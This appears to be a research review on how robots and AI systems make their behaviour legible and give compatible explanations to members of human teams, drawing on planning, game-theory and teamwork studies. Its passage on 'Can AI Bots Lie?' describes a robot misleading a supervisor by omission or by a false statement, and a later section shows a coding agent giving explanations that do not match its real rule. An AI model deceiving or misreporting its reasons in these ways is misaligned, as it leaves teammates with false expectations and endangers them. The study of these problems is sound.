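If two people's regions don't overlap, the robot can make its goal clear to each person in turn. Where they overlap, it informs both people at once but has to use the same movement for both. The division in step 5 keeps a place from scoring well just because many people can see it.

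In a test with one observer who could see only part of the floor, a straight line had a legibility of 0.440. A path designed to be as legible as possible to someone who could see the whole floor scored only 0.333, because its wide curve took the robot out of the observer's sight. The new planner's path scored 0.452, barely better than the straight line, because the robot had to head more towards the wrong goals to stay in view, which cancelled out much of the benefit.

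The planner can also hide the robot's goal from an observer who is given a negative weight. Every test with two observers included one with a negative weight, so the results don't show how well the planner balances the needs of two teammates. All the tests were simulations in a space without obstacles, and the observers stood still in places the planner knew. The paths also became more extreme the longer the search ran, so the formula may keep rewarding exaggeration past the point where real people find it helpful.

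### What people made of the paths

Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, tested robot paths suited to observers with limited views. They recruited 300 participants online to watch videos of a robot waiter from five seats at one restaurant table. In each video the robot was going either to that table or to another, and participants moved a slider to show which table they thought it was going to. Each person saw 60 videos, covering both destinations, all five seats and six paths. Five paths suited one seat each, and the sixth assumed an observer who could see the whole room.

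The planner treats each person as having a 120° field of view. Visibility V is 1 in the centre, falls steadily to 0 at 60° to either side, and is 0 beyond that. A path's score is

L = (1/T) ∫ P(G | position at t) · V(t) dt

so the robot has to be both visible and clear. P depends only on where the robot is now, because a diner may not have seen how it got there.

The paths differed a lot in how long each seat could see them. These are the figures for when the robot was coming to the diners' own table:

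| Path planned for | Seat A | Seat B | Seat C | Seat D | Seat E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who sees everything | 25% | 29% | 32% | 41% | 100% |
| Seat A | 43% | 47% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Seat B | 44% | 50% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Seat E | 28% | 35% | 49% | 100% | 100% |

From every seat, the path for seat B was in view at least as long as any of the other five, so it had the best visibility both on average and in the worst case. The same path isn't always best on both measures. When the robot was going to the other table, the path for seat B was visible from seat A 44% of the time instead of 25%, but its visibility from seat C fell from 68% to 63%.

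People with a limited view correctly inferred the robot's goal for longer on paths designed for their seat than on paths designed for other seats. Their performance depended more on what they could see of the room than on how close their viewpoint was to the one the path was designed for. A robot therefore can't assume that a path that is clear to one teammate will be clear to the person beside them. However, each participant watched alone, so they couldn't see how others reacted to the robot.

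*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) reports a similar online study with 132 people. Its planner keeps the robot in view of the person it is serving and steers it away from paths that seem to lead to the wrong person. Participants watched videos from the viewpoint of the person being served or someone else nearby, and judged whom the robot was approaching. On a score from 0 to 1 that gave more weight to early guesses, the confidence interval was 0.75–0.85 with the new planner and 0.5–0.6 with an ordinary one. The improvement came in the first half of the journey, and by the third quarter the difference was no longer significant.

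These scores combine the two viewpoints, so the second person may have gained less than the first or even ended up worse off. Amirian and colleagues also warn that their method can make the robot zigzag to avoid seeming to head somewhere else. A teammate who already knew its destination would probably find the zigzagging strange.

All these planners depend on a model of what people infer from movement, and researchers usually write that model by hand. Wallkötter and colleagues designed a neural network that could learn such a model from people's guesses about where a robot is going, but so far they have trained it only on scores from existing planners. In a team, a robot could in principle learn a separate model for each person, but it would need enough guesses from each.

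Legibility can also apply to which tasks a robot does and in what order, which is closer to changing the whole policy than to adjusting a single path. Faria gives the example of a warehouse robot whose most efficient route to one item on a list passes several others. A colleague may be confused when the robot doesn't stop for those items. Faria's method chooses actions that serve the task and indicate its purpose, and it improved people's ability to infer the robot's intentions.

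### When to change the plan and when to explain it

Behaving as people expect can cost more than telling them why they are wrong. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2018), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, first circulated in 2017, treat this as a single decision. The robot chooses a plan π and a set of corrections 𝓔 together, to minimise

|𝓔| + α · (C(π) − C*)

Here |𝓔| is the number of corrections, C(π) is the cost of the robot's plan, and C* is the cost of the robot's best plan. The plan must work in reality and be optimal in the person's model after the corrections. α sets how heavily the robot weighs inefficiency. With α = 0, the robot picks whichever plan needs the fewest corrections, and with a large enough α, it always picks its own best plan and explains it.

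In their example, a robot has to photograph something in a damaged building, and the commander expects it to use a passage that rubble now blocks. The best route uses two passages that she doesn't know have opened up. To justify that route, the robot has to tell her about both openings and the blockage. It can instead clear some rubble and take a route that will make sense to her if it tells her only about the blockage. This second plan needs the least explanation, but it still needs some because the route she expects is impossible.

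The researchers used plans of three kinds in their study of people playing the commander, and their averages show how the trade-off works:

| Plan | Corrections | Cost to the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The plan the person expects | 0 | 16 |

If these figures came from a single problem, the robot would do what the person expects when α is below about 0.13, choose the compromise up to 0.5, and follow its own best plan above that. The averages come from different sets of plans, so the thresholds are only an illustration.

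People were about as likely to ask for an explanation when they saw the compromise as when they saw the robot's best plan, because both looked wrong on their map. A compromise therefore shortens the explanation but doesn't make people less likely to want one. This result is based on only 25 cases of compromise plans. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more likely to ask than the other, so teammates may need different values of α.

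The formula counts the corrections the robot gives and assumes only one listener. In a team, the robot may broadcast a correction once, but everyone has to take it in. In the photography example, clearing the rubble saves each listener two corrections. With five listeners it saves ten, and the robot still clears the rubble only once. A larger team is therefore a reason to adapt the behaviour instead of explaining it, as long as everyone expects the same thing, which becomes less likely as the team grows.

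### When no behaviour satisfies everyone

In the original rescue scenario, the commander expects the tool handover at P10 and the insider expects it at P9. The handover can happen in only one place, so the robot will surprise at least one of them.

The definition of explicability limits how much better planning can help. Suppose that D behaves like an ordinary distance, and let d be the smallest distance between a plan one person expects and a plan the other expects. Then for any plan the robot chooses, the plan's distances from the two people's expectations add up to at least d, and the larger is at least d/2. Within these limits, the robot can shift surprise from one person to the other.

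Minimising the total doesn't determine whether the robot should satisfy one person completely or surprise both a little. Under the worst-case rule, it should compromise between their expectations. That may be reasonable when a robot is choosing how fast to drive, but it would be useless for the handover. If the robot stopped halfway between P9 and P10, it would be closer to what each person expected, but neither person would be there to meet it. The planner needs to account for whether people can still do their jobs, which a distance between plans doesn't measure.

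It is usually better to do what one person expects and correct the other's expectation. If the insider's radio is broken and the robot can clear a way to P9, it should meet him there and tell the commander. If he can hear the robot but the commander is too busy to listen, it may be better to do what she expects and tell him. Chakraborti and colleagues' formula extends to this case if the plan has to be optimal in both people's corrected models. If no feasible plan is optimal in both uncorrected models, the robot has to correct at least one of them, even with α = 0.

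If both people expect the robot to begin in the same way, it can also start with those steps and send the correction before their expectations diverge. This wouldn't work in the rescue scenario, because both people expect the robot to start by taking the passage from P1 to P9, which is closed.

When a team repeats a task, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest redesigning the surroundings so that the behaviour people expect is also practical for the robot. In a warehouse, that might mean moving a shelf or marking a handover point on the floor so that everyone expects the robot in the same place before it sets off.

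## Giving everyone the same explanation or fitting it to each person

An AI system can give everyone on a team the same explanation or fit it to each person. Sreedharan and colleagues developed a way to find one explanation for a whole team, but they think the choice may depend on the kind of work and on the robot's relationship with its teammates. A tailored explanation can leave out what the listener already knows, while a shared one lets people know what their colleagues have heard, which in some kinds of work they need to know to act safely.

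### Why one explanation may not suit everyone

People need different explanations partly because different things surprise them. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) gives the example of a household robot heading for the kitchen. The person who told it to clean the kitchen needs no explanation, but someone who didn't hear the order may wonder what it is doing. The proposed robot keeps a simple model of what a user expects it to do next, and explains itself when it does something else. With a separate model for each user, it could explain the trip to one person without interrupting the other.

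A good explanation also depends on the listener's expertise. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, describe a Mars rover that returns to its base before going to watch a sandstorm. An operator asks why it doesn't go straight there. For most operators, a good answer is that the rover needs a new battery pack to watch the storm for half an hour without a break. Someone who designed its planning software only needs to hear which pack it is carrying, because they already know that some packs don't last long enough.

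Both answers can come from one model of the rover. The method makes simpler versions of the model by leaving facts out, and arranges them in a lattice with the full model at the bottom and the simplest version at the top. The robot isn't told which version a user has in mind, but it can rule out any version in which the plan suggested in the user's question would fail. It then looks for the smallest set of missing facts that shows the suggested plan won't work. In a simplified rover problem, the user might not know about three battery thresholds or a storage limit, but it's enough to tell them that the rover can't take a rock sample unless its battery is above 75%.

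In this framework, learning more about the robot can only rule plans out. An explanation that works for the least expert member of a team therefore works for everyone who asks the same question, but experts may ask different questions. In a demonstration, a robot putting groceries away needed a person to put a jar of sugar on a high shelf. The novice asked why the robot couldn't finish the job alone and was told that it couldn't reach the shelf. The expert suggested a particular grip on the jar and was told that a grip that low would make the robot hit the table. The two answers can't contradict each other, because "reach" is a summary of the detailed facts about grips and collisions.

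The method assumes that people's models are incomplete but not wrong, so it doesn't cover the rescue scenario, where both people think a closed passage is open. Sreedharan and colleagues also tested it only on computer-generated questions. But their results allow a rough estimate of how much listening a tailored explanation saves. They measured an explanation's length by the number of changes it makes to the listener's model, and tried answering one question or four at once. If four teammates each have a different question, the robot can answer them separately or give everyone a single explanation that covers all four:

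| Planning problem | Answer to one question | One answer covering four questions | Four separate answers, added up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rover | 3.6 | 10.9 | 14.3 |
| Barman | 6.9 | 17.2 | 27.5 |
| Woodworking | 14.5 | 28.6 | 57.8 |
| Satellite | 18.7 | 43.3 | 74.9 |
| Sokoban | 51.2 | 136.4 | 204.8 |

The common explanation is a quarter to a half shorter than the four separate answers combined, because the answers overlap. But each person has to take in two to three times as much as they would if the robot answered only their question. The comparison is only approximate, because the averages cover slightly different sets of problems and the last column is the first multiplied by four.

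*Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) suggests giving a short answer first and more detail on request, with different levels of detail for bystanders, operators and programmers. This could give a team some of the benefits of both approaches. If everyone hears the short answer together, each person knows that the others have heard it, and the specialists can ask for more.

### When being well informed isn't enough

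Suppose Gita and Hugo are standing on either side of a robot that is holding a long wall panel. When the robot turns, they both have to step forward and take an end. If they both do, each gains 10. If only one of them does, that person loses 20. Anyone who waits gets 0. Let q be the probability that Gita gives to Hugo stepping forward. Her expected gain from stepping forward is

10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20

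This is positive only if q is more than 2/3, and the same goes for Hugo.

Now suppose the robot tells each of them privately that it is about to turn. They both predict the robot correctly, but neither knows whether the other got a message. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will step forward, each expects to lose 5 by stepping forward, so they both wait and miss out on 10.

It might seem that they could solve this by confirming that they got the message. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that confirmations may not help, however many there are. In a version with Gita and Hugo, the robot turns on no more than half of all occasions, and stepping forward when it doesn't turn always costs 20. Only Gita can see what it is going to do. If it is going to turn, her radio automatically sends Hugo's a message, his radio acknowledges it, hers acknowledges the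 acknowledgement, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. If Hugo gets no message, the robot probably isn't going to turn, so he waits.
2. If Gita's radio sends one message and gets no reply, either her message or his reply got lost. It is slightly more likely that hers did, because his radio could reply only if hers arrived. So there is a chance of just over 50% that Hugo heard nothing and is waiting. The chance that he will step forward is below 50%, which is less than the 2/3 she needs, so she waits.
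3. If Hugo's radio replies once and hears nothing more, there is again a chance of just over 50% that his last message got lost. In that case Gita is in the position described in step 2 and is waiting, so he waits too.

The same argument applies after ten messages or a hundred, but it depends on the high penalty for stepping forward alone. If the penalty were 5 instead of 20, each person would need only a 1/3 chance that the other would step forward, and the argument would fail at step 2. Real people are also unlikely to follow the reasoning very far, and most would probably go ahead after ten confirmations. In practice, adding private confirmations is still a poor substitute for telling both people together.

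Common knowledge is enough for coordination here, but it isn't necessary. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate as long as messages rarely fail. Suppose the robot messages Gita and Hugo directly, each message has an independent 90% chance of arriving, and they both know this. They have each agreed to step forward if they get a message. When Gita gets hers, she is 90% sure that Hugo got his, so she expects to gain 7 by stepping forward. With these payoffs, the agreement is worth keeping as long as no more than a third of messages fail.

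*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) defines a fact as a common p-belief if everyone thinks its probability is at least p, everyone thinks the probability that everyone thinks so is at least p, and so on without end. When both messages arrive, their arrival is a common 0.9-belief, well above the 2/3 that Gita and Hugo need. The agreement still matters, because if each expected the other to ignore the message, both would be right to wait. The robot should therefore say what it wants them both to do as well as what it will do.

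Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, point out that perfect coordination requires common knowledge. With the 90% messages, both people step forward 81% of the time, but one of them does so alone 18% of the time. That may be acceptable if it only means a few minutes of waiting, but not if someone could get crushed.

Larger teams often get information in separate groups, such as when a robot briefs the day shift and then the night shift. *Faulty Communication* shows that Rubinstein's problem can persist when more than two people meet publicly but never all together. Briefing each shift separately doesn't by itself let the shifts rely on each other at the handover.

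### Whether people respond to public announcements

Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, tested these ideas in an online game between a butcher and a baker. The players could earn more by making hot dogs and buns together, or take a smaller but certain profit by working alone. The researchers varied what the players knew about the benefit of working together. A player might know about it but not know whether their partner did, or know that their partner knew too. In the common-knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the benefit to both players.

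Kyle Thomas gave rounded results in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). About 15% of people risked trying to work together when they had only private knowledge, 50% when they knew that their partner also knew, and 85% after the loudspeaker announcement. The players were all human and the game was simple, but the decision has the same structure as Gita and Hugo's. This experiment is the best evidence here for giving a team some explanations publicly.

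People also seem to understand what a public event lets them assume about each other's knowledge. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, gave people stories such as one in which two neighbours, Edward and Sally, see a car crash right in front of them. Participants were on average 88% certain that the characters knew about the crash, and still 73% certain of beliefs with six levels of "she knows that he knows". When only one character knew what the other had seen, participants were far less certain of these deeper beliefs.

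De Freitas and colleagues also asked participants whether it was reasonable to attribute even longer chains of belief to the characters. In the stories where one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge, participants wrongly said yes 23% of the time. The researchers compare this error to the "curse of knowledge", the assumption that everybody knows what you know. If people make the same mistake about themselves, someone who gets a private explanation may wrongly assume that the whole team has heard it.

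An explanation is public only when teammates know that the others have received it too, so sending everyone the same words is not enough. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of residents who watch an act of vandalism through gaps in their curtains, each unaware that the others have seen it. A robot that sends identical messages to ten phones could leave each teammate unaware that the others received them. A spoken announcement in a room, or a group chat that shows who has read each message, would come closer to making the explanation public.

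### Announcing the action and keeping the reason private

Public explanations can overload people and reveal private information about a teammate. Suppose the robot gives Hugo the heavy panels because Gita has told it that her shoulder hurts. If it explains this to the whole crew, it discloses her injury. Similarly, if the robot asks people how much they mind each job and then publicly compares their answers to justify its decisions, they may answer less honestly next time.

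The robot can often avoid this by separating the action from the reason. Hugo and the rest of the crew need to know that the heavy panels will arrive on his side, and that everyone else knows it. They don't need to know the reason. The robot can announce where the panels are going and discuss the reason privately with Gita. The announcement is short, so it takes little of anyone's attention.

Withholding reasons works less well when people can infer them. If the crew knows that the robot gives the lightest loads to whoever finds lifting hardest, they can tell who that is from its choices. Withholding reasons also makes it harder to check whether the robot is treating people fairly, and Hugo may resent carrying the heavy panels if nobody will tell him why. Someone the crew trusts could review the private reasons, but that person would then have to be told about Gita's shoulder.

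### What a tailored explanation leaves out

Every tailored explanation omits something, and a true explanation can mislead if it omits the wrong thing. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, imagine a supervisor who asks a robot for a photograph of a swimming pool and can't understand why it is taking such a roundabout route. The robot tells her about rubble in two places, and she accepts the plan. Later that day she learns that a wall beside the pool has collapsed, and asks why the robot didn't go in that way. That route is blocked too. The robot had this information from the start but left it out because the plan already looked optimal to her without it.

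In a team, this omission could harm somebody else, because the supervisor might have sent a colleague in through the collapsed wall. The robot could have avoided the problem by giving a monotonic explanation, which was just as short and would have remained valid after she learned about the wall. When several explanations are equally short, the robot should prefer a monotonic one.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati distinguish omissions like this, which result from trying to be brief, from deliberate deception, which somebody has to program. For example, the robot could have justified its route with one false statement, that there was no door from the engine room to the pool, instead of two true ones. Saying this to the whole team would be riskier than saying it to one person privately, because anyone on the team who had used the door could object.

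They also think that such deception can be justified only by its effects over many interactions, and that people should agree to it in advance. A team could reasonably ask for a similar agreement about omissions. For example, it might let the robot leave out details of its arm movements but require it to mention a blocked route, whoever is listening.

### Testing whether explanations are compatible

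A robot can give different explanations to different people as long as the differences don't matter where their work meets. Let Eᵢ be everything the AI has told person i, and let S be the situations in which two or more people's tasks depend on what it does. As before, π(s) is what the policy does in situation s. The explanations are compatible if they meet three conditions:

1. E₁, E₂, … , Eₙ contain no contradiction when put together.
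2. In every situation in S, each person whose task is involved would correctly predict π(s) from what the AI has told them.
3. They would still predict π(s) if they heard everything that the AI has told their colleagues.

The first condition isn't enough. Suppose a nurse learns that a hospital robot never stops when carrying urgent medicine, and a porter learns that it always stops for a patient's bed. Both rules can be true as long as the robot never meets a bed while carrying urgent medicine. But if it meets one at the lift, the nurse will expect it to keep going and the porter will expect it to stop. The second condition rules out this conflict, because their tasks meet at the lift.

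The third condition applies when people tell each other what the robot told them. Eva and Finn both accepted Fetch's plan until Eva heard what the robot had told Finn, so their explanations would have met only the first two conditions. People may also hear only part of what their colleagues know, and testing every combination of what they might hear would soon become impractical. Monotonic explanations avoid this problem for a given plan.

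Explanations drawn from different levels of the same model always meet the first condition, because each level omits facts without changing them. But they can fail the second. A novice who knows only that the robot can "reach" a shelf may expect it to put the sugar there, while an expert knows that it will stop and ask for help. If the novice has to give that help, their explanation needs that detail, even if it is technical.

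The test is especially useful when a system has several sources of explanations. In *HEXAR* (2026), an architecture for explaining robots, separate components explain functions such as navigation, object handling and task planning, and a selector chooses which one answers a question. One teammate might therefore get an answer from the navigation component and another from the task planner. Both answers could be accurate but imply different arrival times for the robot.

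The main difficulty is knowing what people would predict. For the few situations that matter most, asking them would be safer than relying on the robot's model of what they believe.

### When a language model writes the explanations

A language model usually composes a new explanation each time someone asks. The explanations can vary because the model chooses its words partly at random, people phrase their questions differently, or their earlier conversations with the model were different. Differences in wording are harmless if the explanations lead people to expect the same behaviour.

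Suppose two developers ask a coding agent why it didn't read a certain file. The file was very large and was also listed in .gitignore. The agent tells one developer that it skips files listed there, and tells the other that it skips large files. Both reasons fit the file they asked about. If the agent in fact goes only by size, the developers' expectations compare with its behaviour as follows:

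| Next file | Expected from the .gitignore reason | Expected from the size reason | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, listed | Skip | Skip | Skip |
| Large, not listed | Read | Skip | Skip |
| Small, listed | Skip | Read | Read |
| Small, not listed | Read | Read | Read |

The developers agree about only two of the four kinds of file. The one who heard the .gitignore reason may think that a small file of passwords is safe when it is not. If the agent had given both developers that reason, they would have agreed about all four kinds but been right about only two. A test of such a system therefore has to measure both whether its explanations to different people agree and whether they match what it does.

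A researcher could run this test by having several people ask about the same action in their own words, turning each answer into predictions about new cases, and running the agent on those cases. Comparing the wording of the answers would be easier but less informative, since two answers can share most of their words and still imply different rules.

Developers can reduce the problem by having the system record which rule and which facts produced an action, and using the language model only to put that record into words for each person. The explanations are then no better than the record. *HEXAR* acknowledges the same limit for robots. If the language model itself chose the action, there may be no simple rule to record, and the agent's account of its reasons is a hypothesis that the team should check against what the agent does next.

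### Groups that have to decide together

Some teams use an explanation to decide whether to accept an AI's advice, and do not have to coordinate their actions with the AI's. In *XAI for Group-AI Interaction*, Naiseh, Webb and colleagues (2024) discuss such groups, including boards and medical teams. They suggest adding interactive features and giving explanations in several formats or languages so that people with different backgrounds can use them.

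People in these groups may go along with the AI's recommendation to avoid an argument, or a specialist may give their own opinion no more weight than anyone else's. Naiseh and colleagues therefore propose showing the group more than one explanation and how uncertain the AI is, and asking one member to play devil's advocate. They also suggest explanations that highlight what individual members know, so that, for example, a doctor with relevant expertise is less likely to defer to the system.

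Naiseh and colleagues based these proposals on earlier research and did not test them experimentally. The proposals would suit a medical team choosing a treatment, because the members have time to argue and will end up with one decision. Several competing explanations would be dangerous for Gita and Hugo, who have only a moment to decide whether to step forward. A team that does both kinds of work could discuss the alternatives, but should agree on one account of what the robot will do before anyone has to act on it.

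Naiseh and colleagues also argue that researchers should evaluate explanations on the whole group as well as on individuals. They suggest following groups over time and tracing how information passes between members, which could reveal that some never receive it. They would also test whether an explanation works equally well in groups of different sizes. Group size matters especially for tailored explanations, because each additional member adds another explanation to check against all the others.

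## Effects on coordination and error

Incompatible explanations harm a team in stages. Teammates predict different behavior from the AI system, then act on those predictions in conflicting ways. They discover the mismatch, often late, and have to fix it. This process can stop at any stage, so a disagreement about what the AI will do may have no effect or may ruin the whole task.

### How a mismatch turns into a failure

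Suppose a crew has 100 handovers with a robot in a week. Two people's predictions differ in 20 of them, and in 10 of those the difference changes where somebody goes. The crew notices 7 of the 10 in time and takes 2 minutes to correct each one. The other 3 delay the crew by 30 minutes each. The crew loses 104 minutes in all, 90 of them on the 3 handovers where it didn't notice in time.

If better explanations halved the number of disagreements, they would save 52 minutes. Alternatively, the crew could make a 10-second call before every handover, which would take about 17 minutes in total. If the calls let the crew notice 9 of the 10 mismatches in time, the loss would fall to 48 minutes, plus the time spent on calls. On these figures, the calls save less time than the explanations, but they can also catch mistakes that nobody thought to explain.

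Teammates tend to discover a wrong expectation late because the early signs can still seem consistent with it. For example, the insider waiting at P9 while the robot waits at P4 might think there is only a 10% chance that the robot is going somewhere else, and that otherwise it is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten minutes. After five minutes with no robot, he should raise the 10% only to 18%. Even after nine minutes it is 53%, so he has barely more reason to leave than to stay.

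Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022) point out in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave* that an AI teammate may turn down a request because it lacks the skill, knows of somebody better suited or has too much to do. Two people could therefore interpret the same refusal differently. One might wait for the AI to finish its other work while the other gives the job to a colleague, and the job then gets done twice.

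When all the teammates make the same wrong prediction, they appear at first to be working well together. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, note that a team that shares a mistaken idea of its priorities may have little conflict and coordinate well, but on the wrong things.

### The Überlingen collision

An air accident on the night of 1 July 2002 went through these stages in under a minute. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and warns pilots. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

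Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reported in 2004 that the controller in Zurich had told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the Boeing crew to descend. The controller didn't know this and repeated his instruction. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

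Both crews received consistent automated advice, but the controller didn't receive it. The Boeing crew reported their descent by radio, but he was also handling another aircraft and missed the message. Investigators found the regulations and manuals on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crews had no reliable common rule for conflicts between TCAS and a controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. Everyone can learn such a rule in advance, which helps because nobody could have explained much in those 36 seconds.

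The collision shows that people can die when one member of a team doesn't know what an automated system has told the others. It doesn't show how often this happens, and other things went wrong that night. One controller was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled a visual warning of conflicting flight paths. Because TCAS follows fixed rules, the accident also can't show whether explaining a learned policy would prevent similar errors.

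### What human teams show

A direct experiment would give all members of some teams the same explanation of an AI's policy and give the members of other teams different explanations. It would keep individual accuracy equal and count missed handovers. No such experiment appears to have been published. If a single handover failed 20% of the time in one condition and 10% in the other, researchers would need about 200 teams per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring several handovers per team would reduce that number.

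Most of the evidence about whole teams comes from groups without an AI. In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), John Mathieu and colleagues had 56 pairs of students fly simulated combat missions. Pairs whose mental models of the task and the team were more similar performed better. How well the partners worked together, including how well they coordinated and communicated, fully accounted for this link. This fits the stages above, in which expectations affect the result through what people do.

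Early findings on accuracy were mixed. Lim and Klein report that one study from 2000 found better performance in teams with more accurate mental models, while another from the same year found no significant link. In 2005, Mathieu and colleagues found that the quality of a team's models made no significant difference by itself, but that teams did best when they shared a high-quality model of how to work together.

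Lim and Klein tested both properties in 71 combat teams in the Singapore Armed Forces. The army had assigned the soldiers to teams at random and given every team the same training. Ten weeks after the teams formed, each soldier rated how closely pairs of statements about equipment, tasks and teamwork were related. Lim and Klein measured similarity by comparing the ratings within each team, and accuracy by comparing them with the ratings of three experienced captains. Three weeks later, assessors scored the teams on six military tasks. Both similarity and accuracy predicted the scores.

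Because the mental models were measured before the tasks, success on the tasks is less likely to have made them similar. But a good sergeant might have given a team both similar models and high scores, even if the similarity did not raise the scores. The "correct" answers were also uncertain, since the captains' own models of teamwork were only moderately similar.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, pooled 65 studies in 2010. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link:

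| What the studies measured | Link with how the team worked together | Link with performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of members' mental models | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of members' mental models | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Different knowledge, plus knowing who knows what | 0.62 | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.30 is moderate. If similarity and performance both follow a bell curve, a team with above-average similarity has about a 60% chance of above-average performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. For accuracy, the chance is about 61%. The confidence intervals for similarity and accuracy overlap heavily, so these results don't show that accuracy matters more. The two are also hard to separate, because people who are usually right tend to agree with each other.

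The results depend on how researchers measure mental models. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, pooled 23 studies of similarity alone. The correlation between similarity and how well the team worked together was 0.27 when people had rated how concepts relate to each other, and −0.05 when they had filled in ordinary rating scales. Each figure comes from only five or six studies, but the difference is another reason to be careful with questionnaires.

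These studies examine people's mental models of their task and their human colleagues. They make it likely that a team would also benefit if its members had similar and accurate expectations of an AI, but they don't show how much. The effect could be larger with an AI because people have less experience of how it behaves, or smaller if few of their actions depend on the AI.

### Teams that include an AI

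*Let's Think Together!*, a 2022 study, is more directly relevant. It looked at three-member teams in NeoCITIES, a simulation in which players allocate scarce emergency resources under time pressure. Some teams were all human, some had two people and one AI, and some had one person and two AIs. Only the teams with one AI had more than one person working with it.

In the teams with AI members, the similarity between members' mental models was inconsistent. The human members trusted their AI teammates less and felt that the team shared less understanding. Otherwise, shared understanding developed in much the same way as in the all-human teams, and communication sped it up. Talking about actions and stating goals explicitly were especially helpful in the teams with an AI. This modestly supports having the AI announce what it is about to do. But the researchers varied who was in the team, not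 what members had been told about the AI, so the study can't show whether different explanations caused any of these problems.

Walsh and Feigh (2023), in *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, describe inconsistent expectations as a problem for such teams, since teammates have to anticipate each other to support their joint work. Their experiment, whose results they presented as preliminary, paired one person with one AI. Some participants had complete information about the task and the AI, while others had incomplete information about the task, or about both.

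People with incomplete information about the task alone scored 12.8% lower than those with complete information, and people with incomplete information about both the task and the AI scored 22.2% lower. The difference of about nine percentage points is only a rough estimate of how much not understanding the AI lowers scores, because each figure has a standard error of about five points.

People who understood the AI also improved more with practice, and over time they largely made up for the gaps in their knowledge of the task. Giving the AI a more accurate model of its user did not significantly improve scores, but users took about eight seconds longer without that model. Someone who understands an AI teammate may therefore be able to work around its lack of an accurate model of them, but more slowly. In a larger team, this delay could hold up everyone waiting for that person.

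More accurate expectations don't always lead to better results. Schadd and colleagues studied a person working with AI agents that could ask one another to take over tasks, for example when a teammate was more skilled at a repair. In one condition, the agents explained why they made, accepted or refused these requests. People who got explanations developed more accurate mental models of their teammates, but their teams did not perform better.

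In the researchers' earlier test with agent-only teams, passing tasks around improved performance as long as the agents knew each other's skills accurately, so knowledge of teammates can be valuable in this kind of work. But an explanation helps a person only if it changes a decision that matters while enough of the task is left for the better decision to improve the result. A longer task might have shown a benefit that this one didn't.

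### The time it takes to use an explanation

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) measured both understanding and performance in the building game Minecraft. One kind of explanation was a short phrase describing what the AI was doing. The other was a decision tree showing the whole rule behind its current choice, including the facts it depended on.

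In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions when it paused. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand the AI's decisions, but only the decision tree significantly improved their predictions of its behaviour. In the second experiment, 30 people each built a house with the AI as quickly as they could. The AI could fetch and craft materials but couldn't build.

| Player | Short phrase | Decision tree |
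| --- | --- | --- |
| Less skilled | Faster than with no explanation | No faster than with no explanation |
| More skilled | Slower with explanations overall | Slower with explanations overall |

The explanation that best supported prediction therefore did not make teams fastest. Paleja and colleagues suggest that skilled players already knew well enough what the AI would do, so reading about it only distracted them. These players were also slower when they saw both the AI's policy and its guesses about their own actions.

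The researchers divided players into 17 experts and 13 novices after seeing how quickly they built the house alone, so the difference between the groups should be confirmed with a new sample. Each decision tree had only four possible outcomes, and a realistic policy would probably take longer to read.

A display that everyone has to read could hurt a team with one novice and one expert as much as it helps. It may be better to let each person turn the display off, as long as the information both need for a handover stays visible. People's preferences are not a reliable guide to this choice. Players rated the AI with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the AI without an explanation, even though the tree didn't make them faster.

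Explanations may help most the first time people work with an AI. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* reports a study with 43 people in each analysis. In one task, a person and a robot each had to collect a treasure from behind a door that opened only while the other stood on a button. They could do this in several orders, so both needed to follow the same one. Before the first game, some people saw briefly captioned pictures of the key moments in one strategy, while others watched a video or got no explanation.

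People who saw the key moments, as pictures or as pauses in a video, finished the first game significantly faster than those who got no explanation. An ordinary video didn't significantly shorten that game. In a second task, where a person had to cross a space without colliding with two robots, every kind of explanation shortened the first game.

After more games, the participants played with a new robot that picked a strategy at random and did not announce it. People who had seen explanations were no faster than the others in either task. The researchers think practice had prepared everybody for the maze. The groups had only 7 to 14 people each, so the study could also have missed a small benefit. The abstract reports better collaboration with new robot partners, but that result comes from the first game.

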